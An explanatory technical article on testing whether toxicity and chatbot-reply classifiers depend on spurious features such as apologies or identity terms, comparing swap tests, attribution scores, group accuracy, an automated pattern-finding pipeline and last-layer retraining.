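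Deleting only "I'm sorry" runs into the redundancy problem again, which insertion avoids by starting from a reply with neither phrase. Replacing one phrase with the other fails because A treats them alike. Replacing "gay" with "straight" fails for the same reason, since a classifier that counts every identity term as toxic will give both versions the same score. Replacing "gay" with "tall" would reveal the dependence on identity terms.

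With two suspect phrases, it is safest to run all four versions of each reply: neither phrase, each phrase alone, and both. The four logits also show whether the phrases interact:

interaction = z(both) − z(only "I'm sorry") − z(only "I cannot") + z(neither)

For A and a severe reply, this is 2 − 2 − 2 + 6 = 4, so the joint effect is 4 smaller in size than the sum of the two separate effects. For B, the interaction is 0. Shapley values and integrated gradients did not distinguish B from the classifier 4(s + c − 2sc), which has an interaction of −8.

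Positive and negative changes in the logit can cancel when a developer averages them, as attribution scores can, so the average absolute change is worth reporting too. Any edit may change the logit a little, so the test needs a control, such as inserting "Here is my answer" instead of the apology. Wong and colleagues' test with "christianity" did not include a control.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that running a classifier repeatedly can reveal whether it depends on a feature, which Shapley values and integrated gradients are not guaranteed to do. Their test draws values of the feature at random, runs the classifier on each, and reports a dependence if the output ever changes by more than a set amount. It never reports a dependence when the classifier ignores the feature, and its chance of detecting a real dependence approaches 1 as the number of runs grows. The proof assumes a limit on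 how steeply the output can change. The test can also require many runs, such as about 20,000 for a detection rate above 90% in their example with ten features.

For a single phrase the arithmetic is kinder. If inserting the phrase noticeably changes the logit in a share *q* of replies, a test on *n* random replies finds at least one such change with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a phrase matters in 1% of replies of some kind, a test of 300 such replies has a 95% chance of finding at least one change. So if the test finds no change, the phrase probably matters in fewer than about 1% of replies of that kind. It may still matter in kinds of reply that the test left out.

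### Accuracy in groups defined by feature and label

Editing a text shows whether a classifier uses a feature, but not how many errors this causes on real texts. To measure those errors, developers sort a labelled test set into groups by feature and label, such as "toxic with an apology" and "toxic without one". They then report worst-group accuracy, as Cheng and colleagues and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) do.

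Suppose half of a test set is harmless (d = 0), and the harmful half is split evenly between severe and milder replies, as before. One harmful reply in ten contains an apology. A makes mistakes only on the milder replies that apologise, so its accuracy is 97.5% overall but 50% on harmful replies with an apology. B scores 100% on both measures.

But if every harmful reply in the test set were severe, A would also score 100% in every group. And a classifier that ignores apologies can still do badly on apologetic replies if their instructions are milder than the rest. Group accuracy therefore can't replace the edits, which hold everything else in the reply fixed.

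Small groups also make the measure noisy. If the true accuracy is 80% and a group has 100 texts, the measured accuracy will often be off by four points or more by chance. The lowest score among many groups is therefore partly due to chance, so developers should report the size and accuracy of every group.

### Do attribution scores agree with swap tests?

If attribution scores reliably predicted the results of such tests, developers could skip the edits. Wang and colleagues compared the scores with test results on a larger scale than anyone had before in hate speech detection. They used 16 variants of explanation methods on five models: BERT, RoBERTa, the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and the four- and eight-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, and prompted the other three for a yes or no answer. The comments came from Civil Comments and a Jigsaw collection,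 and mentioned groups defined by race (Black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). The researchers left out comments with slurs because slurs can be legitimate evidence of toxicity.

For each comment *x* about group *g*, they replaced the group's terms with those of every other group *g′* and measured

unfairness(x) = | p(x) − average over g′ of p(x with g′ in place of g) |

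where *p* is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the original. If a comment about Muslims gets 0.80 for "toxic", and the Christian and Jewish versions get 0.60 and 0.70, its unfairness is |0.80 − 0.65| = 0.15.

The formula can miss score changes that go in opposite directions. If the other two versions had scored 0.65 and 0.95, their average would be 0.80 and the unfairness 0, although each differs from the original by 0.15. Because the formula uses probabilities, it also makes the effect of a swap look smaller when the model is confident. Finally, it counts a change in score as unfair even when swapping the target changes how hateful the comment is.

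**Within one model.** Wang and colleagues took the largest absolute score of any identity term in each comment and correlated it with the comment's unfairness. These are the results for race on Civil Comments, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

| Attribution score | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion score, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Deletion score | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |
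| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | not run |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Deletion scores and L2 norms of gradients did well across models and types of bias, so they can help a moderator find the predictions most worth checking. But they are a poor substitute for the swap, because a correlation of 0.32 means the score accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness.

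Standard tests of faithfulness did not identify the methods that best tracked unfairness. On BERT, masking each method's top-ranked words lowered the prediction most for DecompX, but ten other variants tracked unfairness better. The two tests measure the effects of different changes, since masking removes a word and the swap replaces it with another group's term.

In a small study with 48 comments, people used the explanations to rate how biased each prediction was. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with measured unfairness when the deletion scores were shown without signs, and 0.34 when they were shown with signs. Most of the people found the unsigned scores more helpful.

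**Between models.** Wang and colleagues next tried to pick the fairest of several models. The candidates were either an ordinary BERT or RoBERTa and six corrected versions of it, or a language model with four different prompts. They ranked the candidates by the average absolute score of identity terms on a validation set of 200 or 500 comments, and compared this ranking with the ranking by average unfairness on the test set. As a baseline, they also ranked the candidates by unfairness measured directly on the validation set.

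No attribution score consistently matched the baseline of direct measurement. Some scores did well for particular models and types of bias, but the baseline ranked the prompted models perfectly and was the best at picking the fairest candidate. It has an advantage because it measures the same quantity on both sets, which in practice is a reason to use it. The swaps also often take less compute than the explanations.

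Wang and colleagues suggest that a score can work within a model but fail between models because corrections change how a model distributes its attributions, so scores from corrected and ordinary models are not comparable. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the effect of identity terms depends on the surrounding text, whose influence is *k*. One classifier adds 2*k* to the logit for "gay" and 1.8*k* for "straight", while another adds *k* for "gay" and nothing for "straight".

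| | Deletion score of "gay" | Effect of swapping in "straight" |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 2k | 0.2k |
| Second classifier | k | k |

Within each classifier, the deletion scores correlate perfectly with the effect of the swap. But they make the second classifier look fairer than the first, even though the swap changes its logit five times as much. Comparing the scores of "gay" before and after a correction is also a comparison between models, so it can fail in the same way.

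After a correction, a classifier can nearly pass a swap test and still treat comments about two groups less equally than before. One of the corrections added copies of training comments with the groups swapped. For race, it cut BERT's average unfairness from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points. But the gap between comments about Black people and comments about white people in the share of toxic comments missed rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points, and the gap in false alarms rose from 0.5 to 5.9 points. Comments about the two groups differ in more than the groups' names, and the classifier may have come to rely more on those other differences.

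**Penalising the scores.** Wang and colleagues also trained models with attribution penalties, as Kennedy and colleagues had, but chose the penalty's strength using both accuracy and fairness on validation data. The gap in missed toxic comments shrank for all three types of bias. For race, penalising integrated gradients in BERT cut this gap from 8.9 to 2.1 points and average unfairness from 3.6 to 3.0, while accuracy fell by about a point or less. But the gap in false alarms grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points.

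Penalising gradient × input and adding swapped comments reduced average unfairness for race to almost zero (0.001 points, compared with 0.55 for the swapped comments alone). However, the training used the same kind of swap as the test, so a better check would use group names that training had not covered.

A penalty might leave the bias in place and hide it from the scores. To test this, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison of scores and unfairness on BERT models that they had penalised for racial bias. Deletion scores and most L2 norms still picked out the biased predictions. Attention weights became much worse at this, especially after a penalty on attention, and integrated gradients became worse after penalties on gradients. A developer should avoid checking a penalised model with the method used to penalise it, or a closely related one. Even the scores that still worked only ranked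 comments within one model, and did not measure how much bias remained.

**Asking a language model.** Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether bias or stereotypes had influenced its own verdicts on 4,000 comments. It answered yes for 86, which had an average unfairness of only 0.07 points, compared with 2.59 for the others. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B did better on the same verdicts, flagging 399 with an average of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the rest. Even so, most of the total unfairness was in verdicts it did not flag. Flagging the half of the comments with the largest gradient L2 norm worked better, with an average of 5.02 points for the flagged half and 0.09 for the other half. This rule also worked better than asking the language models to list the words that had mattered most.

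Swap tests also work on models that reason in writing, because the tests need only the input and the final verdict. The study excluded these models, along with prompts that ask for written reasoning. This reasoning can vary from run to run, so each version of a text needs several runs. Karvonen and colleagues' experiments used 30 attempts per prompt.

### Finding and testing the features automatically

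Someone still has to think of the features to edit. The UNMASK pipeline of Ravuru and Srivastava automates this as well as the editing:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes patterns that might be spurious. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking for "idiot" or "stupid".
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description. The pipeline also merges patterns that are nearly the same. On Civil Comments, this reduced 1,695 proposals to 223.
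3. A pattern survives if it goes with a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for confirmation, multiplying the odds of the label by at least 1.5 both times. The pipeline keeps the ten best.
4. A screening step looks at texts where the pattern is present but the correct label is not the one it usually goes with. If the classifier still predicts the usual label unusually often, the pattern goes on to the next step.
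5. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without being told what it should be. Failed edits go back for another attempt.
6. The pipeline compares the classifier's probabilities before and after the edits. It counts the classifier as relying on the pattern if the probability of the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

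Writing the patterns as code means that the same rule can find a feature, verify its removal and later sort the training data into groups. All ten patterns from Civil Comments passed the last step for both BERT and RoBERTa:

| Pattern removed | BERT, change in probability of "toxic" (points) | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory terms | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | −52.1 | −51.0 |
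| Terms for racism or supremacy | −49.5 | −49.2 |
| Terms for sexual orientation | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | −48.5 | −47.8 |
| Social issues such as racism and sexism | −48.3 | −48.4 |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | −46.3 | −45.2 |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
| Interjections | −24.3 | −28.4 |

Six of the patterns contain identity terms, although the pipeline had no identity labels. In a simple ranking of words by their association with toxicity, the top ten were all insults.

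The sizes of the effects are less reliable than the list. When a comment contains several of the patterns, GPT-4o tries to remove them all, and the whole fall in probability counts towards each. If an edit removes "you", "idiot" and "Muslims" from one comment, the fall due to "idiot" also appears in the rows for the other two. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe the figures as upper bounds. When Ebert and colleagues inserted identity terms into harmless Wikipedia comments, the probability of "toxic" rose by only 6 points on average. The texts were different, but the result suggests that identity terms alone account for much less than 40 to 50 points.

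Edits to derogatory terms are harder to interpret. If "you idiot" is all that makes a comment toxic, any edit that removes the insult also makes the comment harmless. Either the pipeline rejects every attempt, or Qwen3-32B wrongly approves one and the classifier is right to give a lower probability of toxicity. If the comment is still toxic for other reasons, the same drop is an error, because the classifier has missed the remaining abuse.

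Ravuru and Srivastava had a graduate-level reviewer check 100 of the edits, 50 of them from Civil Comments. The reviewer found that 49 of those 50 kept the correct label. This is reassuring about the average edit, but the check included only five edits for each pattern. Even if all five edits to derogatory terms were correct, the true error rate for that pattern could easily be 30%. A yes/no label also doesn't record how toxic a comment is, so an edit could turn a vicious comment into a barely toxic one and still pass the review.

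A test on film reviews supports the pipeline, which proposed words such as "terrible" and "excellent" that are core features of a review's sentiment. Rewriting the reviews without these words changed BERT's predictions by less than one point on average, and the pipeline correctly reported no reliance on spurious features. So the procedure does not automatically produce large effects for words that matter to the task. But it may be easier to rewrite a bad review without "terrible" than an insult without an insulting word, so the test doesn't show whether the same is true for toxicity. To find out, several people would need to label the original and edited comments without knowing which was which, and the analysis should use only pairs with the same label.

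### Retraining the last layer

The pipeline uses its patterns to correct the classifier with a method from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). A developer trains the classifier in the ordinary way, then freezes the encoder and learns only new output weights *w* and a new constant *b* for its vector *h*. The developer learns these from a small data set in which the spurious feature doesn't predict the label. *BiasFlow* (2026) points out that other common corrections, such as giving some examples more weight during training, can change the entire network.

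The method depends on the encoder having already learned the core features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, where 95% of the training images showed a bird on its usual background. The network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% on test images with backgrounds to 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds but was giving too much weight to the backgrounds.

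Suppose *h* in classifier A consists of two numbers, the harm *d* and *u*, which is 1 if the reply contains either apology. Their ordinary weights are 6 and −4. If the retraining data contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies with and without apologies, and the apologetic replies are otherwise like the rest, using *u* no longer helps. Its weight falls to about zero, and A becomes B.

For each pattern in Civil Comments, Ravuru and Srivastava formed four groups of comments (toxic and non-toxic, with and without the pattern) and cut them to equal size. They measured accuracy on 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels.

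| Classifier | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.0% | 71.8% |
| RoBERTa | 55.7% | 72.1% |

The automatic patterns did about as well as the hand-labelled groups used by Kirichenko and colleagues, which reached 70.1%. The patterns also added to what the retraining recipe achieved alone, since groups based on the statistically screened word list gave BERT only 68.2%. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

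Balancing the groups for derogatory terms also trains the last layer to give less weight to insults, which are core features. The 16 test groups might not reveal any resulting harm, because none of them separates comments with insults from comments without them. A developer should review the list of patterns and remove the core features before using it for retraining.

Another correction trains the main classifier alongside a simple one that sees only the spurious patterns. With this correction, the pipeline's patterns made BERT more accurate on non-toxic comments about each of the eight identities, but less accurate on toxic ones, than simpler lists of patterns did on average. Khani and Liang saw the same trade-off for "gay" when they replaced identity terms with a placeholder.

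Last-layer retraining can't remove a feature that the encoder has mixed with a core feature. If *h* contained only the number 6d − 4u, new weights could rescale it but not separate the harm from the apology. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found signs of this in a skin lesion classifier. In the training images, coloured patches on the skin appeared only next to benign lesions. Retraining raised accuracy on the worst group, malignant lesions without a patch, from 64% to 86%. But some of the internal features it kept responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise.

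The evidence for those mixed features comes from highlight maps, which Le and colleagues admit may be inaccurate, but their accuracy figures also suggest mixing. After retraining, accuracy was still 18 points higher for benign lesions with a patch than without one, and 13 points higher for malignant lesions. The images with and without patches may differ in other ways, so adding or removing patches in the same images would be a more conclusive test. An encoder can also lose a core feature before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore retrain on features from all the layers and report better worst-group accuracy.

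Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the edit test on corrected BERT classifiers, using edited texts held out of the retraining. The average effect of removing the patterns was 62% smaller than before, so more than a third of the measured reliance remained. They do not name the task, so the figure may come from their sentence pairs rather than from toxicity classification. These results support the claim that retraining reduced the classifiers' dependence on the patterns, but refute the claim that it eliminated that dependence.

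### A procedure for showing removal

The following procedure would test whether a correction has removed a chatbot-reply classifier's dependence on apologies.

1. **List the features and the pass mark in advance.** The list should include "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and likely substitutes such as "Unfortunately". Keep some of the substitutes out of the correction itself, to find out whether it generalises. Decide how small an effect will count as none, for example an average absolute change in the logit no larger than that of a neutral phrase, with fewer than 1% of verdicts changing.

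2. **Train a fair comparison classifier.** It should have the same design and training data as the corrected one and lack only the correction. Train each several times from different random starting points, because two ordinary classifiers may use different apologies.

3. **Write the test texts.** Use at least several hundred harmful and harmless replies, including many milder ones near the cut-off, where an apology can change the verdict. Write each with neither phrase, with each phrase alone, with both, and with a neutral phrase of similar length. Vary where the phrases appear. Ask several people to label the versions without knowing the purpose, and set aside any reply whose correct label changes.

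4. **Run both classifiers on every version.** For single and joint edits, report the average change in the logit, the average absolute change, the largest change and the share of verdicts that change. If the comparison classifier doesn't respond to the apologies either, there was no dependence for the correction to remove. If one classifier's logits vary less overall, compare the changes with the effect of deleting the harmful instructions, which should still be large in both.

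5. **Measure accuracy in every group.** Use real replies that played no part in the correction, and sort them by label and by the presence of each phrase. Give the number of replies in each group. Wang and colleagues found that gaps in group accuracy on their validation sets of 200 or 500 comments predicted the ranking of models on the test set no better than chance, so small groups are not enough.

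6. **Add the distribution of attribution scores.** Compute the scores of all the listed phrases over all the texts, for both classifiers, in logits and with a method that training did not target. Publish the full distributions on one scale instead of a single coloured reply. If a few replies still have large scores for an apology, edit those replies and run them again, because they may belong to a kind that the test set missed.
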